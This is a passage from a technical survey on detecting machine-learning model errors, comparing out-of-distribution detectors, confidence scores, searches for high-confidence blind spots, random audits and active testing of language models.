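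Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions can use the same scores, and only the test differs. Errors are easier to define than unfamiliarity. There is no obvious brightness factor at which a picture becomes OOD, and people could disagree about whether the white dog is OOD. But if the model classifies the dog as a cat, the picture is clearly out-of-model-scope, because the prediction is wrong.

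### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To measure how much the two tasks differ, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as training data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs of SVHN) and paired each with nine OOD data sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained familiar images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained images deliberately altered to cause errors. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 tests.

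One study simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by flagging exactly the images known to be OOD, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. In the median test with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. In tests with changed conditions or deliberately altered images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 familiar inputs, so it makes 500 errors on them. If the test also contains 10,000 inputs from new classes, all of which the classifier gets wrong, the detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or about 5%. If there are only 100 new-class inputs, it misses 500 of 600, or about 83%. Perfect OOD detection would therefore miss most errors in a deployed system where new classes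 are rare.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence, energy, two variants that first clip unusually high feature values, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data and flags anything outside them. The ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead at catching OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could have picked the wrong one for finding errors.

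The same work suggests a simple improvement, which is to leave misclassified training pictures out of the reference data. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. These pictures are familiar because the network trained on them, but they are poor examples of inputs it handles well. With such pictures left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were real stayed at about 68%.

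These networks are old and the pictures are small, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The main result doesn't depend on those figures, because even a perfect OOD detector would accept the familiar inputs that a model gets wrong.

### Monitors for landing aircraft

Recent work on aviation treats unfamiliar inputs and model errors as separate risks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors around a network that locates the runway in a camera image during landing. They work in sequence:

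- *Operating conditions.* This monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for which the engineers designed the system. It uses other sensors, not the image.
- *Unfamiliar images.* This one measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags values that were very rare in the training images.
- *Model scope.* After the network has processed the image, this monitor compares its internal features with those recorded for correct detections in training.

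Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input. A network's features may be unusual because the image is strange or because the network processed an ordinary image incorrectly, and the features alone aren't enough to tell which. Dario and colleagues therefore classify most published OOD scores as out-of-model-scope monitors.

They also judge the monitors by the network's errors. An image counts as dangerous if the network misses the runway or marks its position too inaccurately. They measure the share of dangerous images that a monitor rejects, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it rejects.

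Training data can include inputs from outside a model's intended use. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the specified operating conditions, so Dario and colleagues removed the rest. If they had kept them, a monitor based on the training data would have treated some images from outside those conditions as familiar.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense, to describe an image in which their network doesn't find enough task-related features. The network marks four points of the runway in an image, from which the system can compute the aircraft's position. They broke the network's internal features down into 512 recurring patterns and separated those related to the task, such as runway edges, from those related to style, such as haze.

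A monitor that used 34 of the 512 patterns had an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial data set. This result is promising, but it may not carry over to errors in general. If the network finds the runway's edges but misplaces a corner, the image is out-of-model-scope by Guérin and colleagues' definition, but not necessarily by Valentin and colleagues' definition.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

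So far this section has assumed a perfect detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector built on an ordinary classifier can't be relied on even to find unfamiliar inputs. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes, so a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If some of the dog's features match those of a truck, the network may confidently classify the dog as a truck.

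In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) was 95% accurate on those classes. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because nothing in the training had required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

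Distance-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which of its classes to choose. According to Li and colleagues, neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, some ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the model is rightly unsure about them. Logit-based scores separated these pictures from out-of-distribution pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

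This second failure is less serious for someone looking for errors. A picture with several objects is familiar, but the prediction for it may well be wrong, so low confidence is useful. In another example, the problem is reversed. A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs, Multi-NLI, accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another, SNLI, as familiar. The model can still be right about many of these pairs, because both collections use the same three labels. The dog labelled "cat", by contrast, is both an unfamiliar input and an error, and neither kind of score can be expected to find it.

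Useful features may also be present but hard to pick out. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in feature space that worked best for a known OOD set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

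A numerical example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs scores each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both groups, scores each input by how far to the right it lies, which gives 0.92. The wrong model is the better detector only because the OOD inputs are on the right. If they were on the left, it would do far worse than guessing.

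### Outlier exposure, larger models and combined scores

Li and colleagues tested the main replies to this argument. One of them, *outlier exposure*, adds OOD examples to the training data and teaches the network to give every class the same probability on them. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the network worse at its main task, and accuracy fell by more than 10% under changed conditions. The method can therefore create errors while making unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

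A related idea is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. That class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It therefore helps if developers can roughly predict which unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

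A stronger reply is that larger models trained on more data learn more features, including some that a narrow task doesn't require. Detection does improve with scale. To see how much room for improvement was left, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier with labels to separate features of ImageNet pictures from those of a difficult OOD set. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect, and the best ordinary score was well below the classifier's. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate some of the features that a linear one can't. The gap between the ordinary scores and the linear classifier is better evidence for their case.

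Combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one should help when the two fail on different inputs. On a set of textures, adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence improved detection for some networks. On two other sets, the sum was not clearly better than the better of the two scores alone. If an unfamiliar object has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits, so no combination of the two scores can tell them apart.

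By this argument, OOD scores from a classifier come with no guarantee, but they still work well on many far OOD images.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a large class of networks become confident, rather than unsure, when an input is extremely unlike their training data.

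The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes share the highest rate, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical rates in every direction within a region.

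Suppose the logits in the last region are 2 + 0.5α for "cat" and 1 + 0.3α for "dog". The gap between them is 1 + 0.2α, so the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.77 at α = 1 to 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.99998 at α = 50, even though the input has not become more like a cat. Temperature scaling would only slow the rise, because it divides both logits by the same number.

The energy score has the same weakness whenever the largest logit keeps growing. A score based on distance from the training data does better because that distance grows with α. Hein and colleagues also proposed training networks to give low confidence on noise images, which is similar to outlier exposure, but the theorem still applies to networks trained this way.

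The result rules out a general guarantee that confidence falls with distance from the training data. It matters less for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a real image can be from that data. It also doesn't explain the white dog example, since that image is close to the training data.

### What features add to softmax confidence

A feature-based score helps find errors only if it adds information to the model's own confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examined which scores do this for ImageNet classifiers. In principle, features could add information because the vision transformer ViT-B/16 represents an image with 768 of them, while confidence is a single number. At any given point in feature space, small changes in 767 of 768 independent directions leave confidence practically unchanged.

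Most feature-based scores added little to the classifier's confidence. Comparing an image with training examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training examples, improved the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. When Shin and Kim combined the score with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They argue that such a score mostly measures how well an image fits its class compared with the others, which is information the classifier's last layer has already used to compute the confidence.

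What did add something was the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the directions in which the training data vary most. Shin and Kim built a detector called CANARY on it. CANARY keeps the residuals of the correctly classified training images and measures how far a new image's residual is from the 100th nearest one in its predicted class. It then turns this distance and the confidence into ranks between 0 and 1, where a low rank means that few correct predictions look as suspect, and combines them:

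S = w ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) ln(residual rank)

A lower S makes the prediction more suspect. The weight w is fitted on familiar data and lies between 0.70 and 0.95 for the ImageNet networks, so confidence always counts more than the residual. For example, an image might have a confidence rank of 0.5 and a very unusual residual, with a rank of 0.01. If w is 0.8, its prediction is as suspect as one for an image with an average residual (rank 0.5) and a confidence rank of 0.19. If w is 0.95, as for the strongest networks, the equivalent confidence rank is 0.41, so the unusual residual has little effect.

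Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, including noise, blur, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. They measured how well each detector ranked errors after allowing for differences in accuracy. CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of the 385 cases. The average AUROCs for three of the networks show that the gains were small:

| Network | Softmax confidence | CANARY | Mahalanobis distance alone |
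|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.4231 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.8070 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.7756 |

CANARY increases the share of pairs of wrong and right predictions that are put in the proper order by only 0.08 percentage points on ViT-B/16, and by 0.88 points on EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence is a weaker signal. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning support the same pattern. The version with the less reliable confidence gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08. The 382 cases are therefore good evidence that CANARY rarely does harm, but not that it finds many more errors.

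The last column shows how different the two tasks can be. Mahalanobis distance can detect far OOD images well on a network with the same design as ViT-B/16, but it was worse than guessing at finding errors here.

CANARY can't find an error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class in every feature. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit, which applies to the white dog if the network has learned only colour. The misleading photographs also remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.69 on ViT-B/16.

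### One score for errors and another for outliers

CANARY merges two signals into a single number. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead set a separate threshold for each. Their system accepts a prediction only if the OOD score indicates that the input is familiar and the softmax confidence is high enough. They tested this on mixtures of familiar and OOD images and counted every accepted OOD image as an error. The table shows the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, for confidence alone and for the best of 18 additional scores.

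| Training data and OOD images | Confidence alone | With the best second score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 7.7% |

A second score clearly helped with far OOD images and helped less with near ones. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, chosen with the test labels, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

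In a smaller experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds beforehand on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD data. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 24.4 with confidence alone and 26.0 with both scores, but thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9. The second score raised F1, but by less than knowing the OOD inputs in advance would have.

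### Predictions that survive small changes

Another way to look for errors is to change the input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur or stronger contrast. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how much the confidence changes.

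In every family of models, the score predicted errors on unaltered test images less well than confidence did. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share of changes that left the class the same had an AUROC of only 0.508, about the same as guessing.

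The explanation involves the *margin*, the gap between the two largest logits. The predicted class changes only if another logit overtakes the largest one, so the changes in the logits must add up to at least the margin. If the logits are 5 and 1, lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 still leaves a gap of 2. Consistency could add information beyond the margin only if the logits of wrongly classified images moved more than those of correctly classified images with the same margin. Kalita and Singh measured this and found almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.515. Whether a prediction flips depends mostly on the margin, which is available from the model's output without extra computation.

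Consistency is more useful when noise has corrupted the image and inflated the model's confidence. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring the image was the most useful change, probably because it removes part of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise tends to flip. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combination of confidence and consistency on other kinds of corruption and then applied it to noise, the gain practically disappeared, so a developer would have to know in advance that noise was the problem.

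A test on retinal scans shows that wrong predictions can be stable. One of the four classes of scan was drusen (deposits under the retina), which made up 8% of the training data and a quarter of the test data. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions. When Kalita and Singh corrected the models' outputs for the true class frequencies in the test, the average share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The models had a blind spot in a class they had seen in training, and information about how common that class was reduced it without a better measure of stability.

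### Deliberately crafted inputs

People can also alter an input on purpose to make a model fail, often so slightly that the change is hard to see. Such an input may look familiar to a person and still get a very confident wrong prediction. In Kalita and Singh's tests, using confidence to tell normal images from slightly altered ones gave an AUROC of 0.37, so the altered images tended to get higher confidence. Using the consistency score instead gave an AUROC of 0.83.

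That result assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. One who does know about it can try to fool both the detector and the model. When Kalita and Singh simulated this with somewhat larger alterations, the AUROC of the consistency score fell as low as 0.09, because the altered images had become more stable than normal ones. But only 6% of these attempts changed the model's prediction, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored the detector. They did not test stronger attacks of this kind, which might evade the detector and still change the prediction more often.

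## Searching among the confident predictions

Reviewers who use low confidence, ensemble disagreement or OOD scores to choose what to check will rarely find high-confidence errors on inputs that resemble the training data. Some methods therefore search only among high-confidence predictions. They select which of these to check using human guesses, the errors found so far, or random sampling.

### Paying people to find errors

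In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One of their classifiers detected hate speech, so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it. Checking random pages would take far too long to find the hateful pages this classifier missed. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those 20,000 pages would also include about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged.

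The payment scheme took several attempts. At first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. But they had to wait minutes or hours for trusted judges to check the pages. When the researchers began showing the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were much easier to find. Some cheated by sending random addresses and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more for errors the classifier was more confident about.

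Attenberg and colleagues compared the submitted pages with a sample that took equal numbers of pages from every level of confidence:

| Classifier | Errors in the comparison sample | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

The comparison sample already had a higher error rate than a purely random one, because it contained more low-confidence predictions. Most of its errors were near misses. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

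The errors the workers found also shared some patterns. A new model trained on some of them could tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones among the rest. It did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, so the two methods had evidently found different kinds of error.

The 27% measures how well people search, not how often the classifier is wrong. People also find only the errors they think to look for. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them a starting point by learning simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then challenging workers to find examples that contradict them. For the classifier of cats and dogs, a rule might be "white animals are cats", which would prompt workers to look for white dogs.

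### Partitions and a bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search. Their method needs the model's predictions and confidence scores, but not its training data or internal workings. It has three steps:

1. *Keep the confident predictions.* The designer picks a critical class, for which false positives are costly, and keeps every input that the model assigned to this class with a confidence above 0.65.
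2. *Partition them.* An algorithm divides these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as a combination of words that its texts contain.
3. *Query the groups.* The method draws a random input from one group, asks the oracle for its label, and uses the answer to choose the next group.

The third step is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are almost untried. Here each group is a machine, or *arm*, and an error is a payout. After one query in each group, the method always picks the group with the highest value of

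average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of queries and n the number in that group. The second term is a bonus for groups that the method knows little about. If we ignore the cost of labelling, 20 queries might give these scores:

| Group | Queries | Errors found | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
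| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.22 | **1.47** |

The next query goes to C because four queries are too few to judge it, even though A has the higher share of errors so far.

A group can run out of inputs, unlike a slot machine, so the method gives old results less weight as it uses up the group. If ten inputs were left just after a query and five are left now, the result of that query gets half its original weight.

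Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections, each with a different gap between training and test data:

| Collection | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences with opinions on films | Some groups of negative sentences removed from the training data |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences | Some groups of sentences removed in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books |
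| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Only black dogs and no black cats in the training data |

The budget was 20% of the confident predictions in the critical class. The experiments compared the bandit with random choice, with querying the least confident of these predictions, and with two distance-based searches that queried the inputs farthest from the training data. Searches were measured by *regret*, which is how much less reward a search earns than it would by always querying the best group. The bandit had the lowest regret, even though, unlike the distance-based searches, it had no access to the training data. On the photographs, it often queried a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and seldom queried white cats. It kept querying the chihuahuas until none were left.

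A budget of 20% is large, though. With 100,000 confident predictions, it would mean 20,000 labels.

### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. The first assumption held reasonably well in these tests. Errors were more concentrated than in random groups of the same sizes, with the entropy of their distribution over the groups 32% to 37% lower. But the researchers had created some of the clusters by removing whole groups from the training data. If errors were spread evenly over the groups, the bandit would do no better than choosing groups at random.

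Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, studied what to do when the features are inadequate. In their example, clinics without a CT scanner record some cases of lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records learns the mistake, and an oracle who sees only the same records would repeat it. More labels don't help, so the clinics need a new measurement.

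Zhang and colleagues choose among candidate measurements by trying each on a few cases, discarding the worse half, and repeating with the rest. With eight candidates and a budget of 240 measurements, an equal split gives each candidate 30. If the clinics instead discard half after each of three rounds, the winner gets 10 + 20 + 40 = 70, which leaves more data for retraining the model.

However, this approach assumes that high-confidence predictions are correct and looks for the missing class only among the uncertain ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem would be intractable without this assumption, because nobody could supply true labels from inadequate features. Their method therefore cannot discover a disease that the model confidently classifies as asthma.

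### What a search should reward

The bandit earns the same reward for every error, however similar it is to the last one. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) shows the result for a classifier trained without black cats. Most of the first five errors the bandit found were near-identical pictures of tabby cats beside a cage, and developers learn almost nothing new from each additional one.

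Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how much of the pool it covers:

U = sum over all inputs x of (confidence in x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

Suppose the pool contains 30 tabbies and 10 black cats, all with a confidence of 0.9, and similarity is 1 within each kind and 0 between them. The first error found among the tabbies adds 27 to the reward, and a second adds nothing. The first error found among the black cats adds 9, so after finding a tabby error, the search can increase the reward only by moving to the black cats.

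On four collections like those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, this search earned 24% to 46% more of the new reward than the bandit. It earned 48% to 74% as much as a search given the locations of all the errors in advance. Its advantage over the bandit is unsurprising, since the bandit was designed to maximise a different reward.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a more serious problem when they repeated the test on 1,000 random samples from each collection. Querying the least confident predictions earned more of the coverage reward than the coverage search did, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. According to Maurer and Bennette, the reward is flawed because an error earns credit for being near confident predictions even if the model was not very confident in the error itself. Low-confidence errors are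 easier to find, so a search can earn more by collecting them.

They also object to counting every error above 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of its predictions at that confidence, so finding such errors reveals nothing that the confidence did not already imply. They propose to measure a search by its *standardized discovery ratio*:

SDR = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the queried inputs

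The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number expected if the confidence scores are right. A search that makes 100 queries at confidence 0.7 and finds 30 errors has a ratio of 1. One that makes 100 queries at confidence 0.95 and finds 15 errors has a ratio of 3. The second search finds half as many errors but gives much better evidence of a blind spot.

The ratio can be high even if the model is calibrated as a whole. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 100 are wrong, as calibration requires, but all 100 are for images of white dogs. A search that queries 50 of those images finds 50 errors, while the confidence implies five, so the ratio is 10. Random queries would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio is therefore a better measure of a search for blind spots than the number of errors.

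Maurer and Bennette built a search that scores each error it finds as −log(1 − confidence), which is 1.2 at confidence 0.7 and 4.6 at 0.99. It also subtracts a penalty if the errors found are far from the rest of the pool. On the photographs of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two collections of film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the searches did about equally well.

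*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* tested the older searches on three image collections, with 1,000 runs of 50 queries each. On two of the collections, the bandit and the coverage search had ratios close to 1, the same as random choice. The errors the bandit found were about as spread out as those the other searches found, so it probably got stuck on one kind of error less often than Bansal and Weld feared.

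The paper's own search did better. For each image, it measures how much the pixels must change before the predicted class changes, then subtracts the typical amount for predictions of the same confidence. It queries the images with the lowest results, whose predictions are unusually fragile for their confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found four times as many errors as the model's confidence implied after 20 queries, and more than twice as many after 50. Most of the errors it found first were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which fits a training set without black cats.

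Kalita and Singh later found that stability under mild changes adds almost no information beyond the model's own confidence on ordinary images. The two results may differ because the earlier search looks for the smallest change that flips a prediction, while Kalita and Singh applied a fixed set of changes. The researchers had also built a fault into each of the three classifiers, for example by training on colour images and testing on grey ones, so it is uncertain how well fragility would reveal a fault that nobody had planted.

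### Describing failing groups with language models

Once developers find a model's errors, they also need to know what the errors have in common, and language models can now help with this. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) analysed the failures of 83 models on 35 data sets and sorted them into a common set of error types. Two of the types, leaving out required details and misreading the question, had received little attention in research. Developers can use such a list to decide where to look, but an error type such as "misreads the question" is not yet a blind spot, because it doesn't identify which questions the model will misread.

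A description of a failing group also has to be checked against the model's correct answers. If 60% of a model's errors on a mathematics test involve fractions, the model is worse at fractions than at other topics only if fewer than 60% of the questions involve them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares methods that differ in this respect. One gives a language model only the wrongly answered questions and asks what they share, while another asks how they differ from the correctly answered ones. The study first used the questions' existing topic labels to identify groups on which models often failed, then checked whether each method found those groups. Any automatic description needs a similar check, which can be done by labelling new examples that fit it.

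Other methods choose or write the test inputs as they go. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses active learning to search for failing groups. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions with a tree search, which, like the bandit, divides its effort between areas where the model has already failed and areas that have hardly been tested. It then groups the failures, which covered a much broader range than those found with fixed benchmarks. The paper recommends that people check a selection of the results. This matters because a generated question can come with a wrong answer, and the search would then count a correct response as a failure.

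*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) used descriptions to look for errors beyond those already found. The researchers showed people or GPT-3.5 a confident error made by a smaller model and asked for two hypotheses, one about what caused that error and one about a different cause that might produce other errors. The people or GPT-3.5 then wrote new examples to fit each hypothesis, and the researchers added these to the training data.

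Across three tasks and two models, BERT and Llama 2, this reduced the number of confident errors by 19% on average, while accuracy stayed about the same. Examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by 22% and examples from people by 16%, although the human examples worked better on some tasks. The human examples cost more than ten times as much. All these models are old, and many of the errors came from deliberately altered text, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The drop in errors is also only indirect evidence that the hypotheses were correct, since extra training examples can help for other reasons.

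### Random audits

A search may find no errors because it covered the wrong predictions. A *random audit* avoids this problem by labelling predictions drawn at random. To measure confident errors, the auditor draws only from the confident predictions.

If a share p of these predictions is wrong, the chance that n random labels include no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 200 labels, this is 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13, so the audit misses every error 13% of the time. With 300 labels, the chance falls to just under 5%. An auditor who checks 300 predictions and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n:

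| Random labels, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The size of the pool hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate, as long as the pool is much larger than the sample. But if 1% of a million confident predictions are wrong, an audit of 300 would find about three of the 10,000 errors. The estimate would also be rough, since three errors in 300 labels are compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 2.9%.

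Random sampling can easily miss a small blind spot. If the blind spot contains 0.1% of the confident predictions, 300 random labels have only a 26% chance of including one of them. Developers who suspect a particular group, such as scans from one hospital, should draw a separate sample from it. The 3/n limit then applies to that group, however rare it is in the pool.

The labels must also be very accurate. Suppose that 1% of the confident predictions are wrong, and that annotators mistakenly mark 1% of the correct ones as errors. An audit of 300 confident predictions would then turn up about six apparent errors, only half of them real. Having a second annotator check each apparent error takes little time, because there are so few.

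A language model could check thousands of predictions instead of 300, but relying on its labels is risky. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 social science hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing on the economy than another's. Even with the strongest models they tested, the labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

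When no real difference existed, 100 human labels led to a false finding about 10% of the time. Adding many model labels without correction raised this to 30–40%, because a bias the labels share doesn't average out. Baumann and colleagues also tested statistical corrections, which prevented most false findings but made real differences harder to detect.

### Active testing

A random audit uses most of its labels on correct predictions. *Active testing* instead chooses examples whose labels should be informative about a model's error rate, then corrects for the non-random choice.

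Suppose a pool has 1,000 predictions. A signal marks 100 of them as suspect, and 30 of these are wrong. Of the other 900, 18 are wrong, so the true error rate is 4.8%. A tester who labels 50 from each group will find about 15 errors among the suspect predictions and one among the others. The raw error rate in the sample is 16%, more than three times too high. But each label from the suspect group represents two predictions and each label from the other group represents 18, so the corrected estimate is

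(15 × 2 + 1 × 18) / 1,000 = 4.8%

The same idea works if every input has its own probability of selection. To estimate the error rate from a single draw out of N inputs, the tester divides the loss (1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction) by N × q, where q is the probability of selecting that input. An input with a high q comes up more often but counts for less each time. These effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average as long as no probability is zero.

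The probabilities do affect how much the estimate varies. Take four predictions, of which one is wrong, and draw one label:

| Chance of selecting the wrong prediction | Estimate if selected | Estimate otherwise | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random choice) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 (signal finds it suspect) | 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 (signal finds it safe) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

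The variance is half that of random choice when the signal flags the error as suspect, but three times that of random choice when the error is a confident one and the signal rates it as safe. In the second case, the estimate is 0 nine times out of ten and an impossible 250% the tenth time. Confident errors can therefore make an unbiased estimate badly misleading in a single test.

For M draws from a pool of N without replacement, the weight of the m-th label is

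v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

This accounts for the inputs already drawn. If every remaining input is equally likely to be next, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary random sample.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to language models that classify text. The best q is proportional to the loss on each input, which is unknown before labelling. They estimate the loss with a second model, the *surrogate*, which is given a few labelled examples in its prompt. They assign a higher probability to inputs on which the two models disagree.

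The median squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random choice, across four data sets, four versions of the tested model and budgets of up to 400 labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model with 70 billion. The surrogate's uncertainty alone was also a good guide to which inputs to label, so the tester can run the larger model on only those inputs.

The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped test a model of the same size on film reviews. Wrong labels in the data set caused the failure. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews on which the tested model's loss was above 5, meaning it gave the official label a probability below 0.7%. The official label was wrong in 75% of them. When they removed all 136 reviews with a loss above 3, the method worked again. Traub and colleagues had found the same problem with image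 classifiers.

The method is easier to apply to classification, where the model's answer is a single label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models that write out their answers. The direct extension, which averages the surrogate's uncertainty over all the tokens of an answer, did not beat random choice on any of the paper's four benchmarks. This is partly because the average is also high when the surrogate could phrase the same answer in many ways, and partly because modern models are so confident that their uncertainties all fall in a narrow range.

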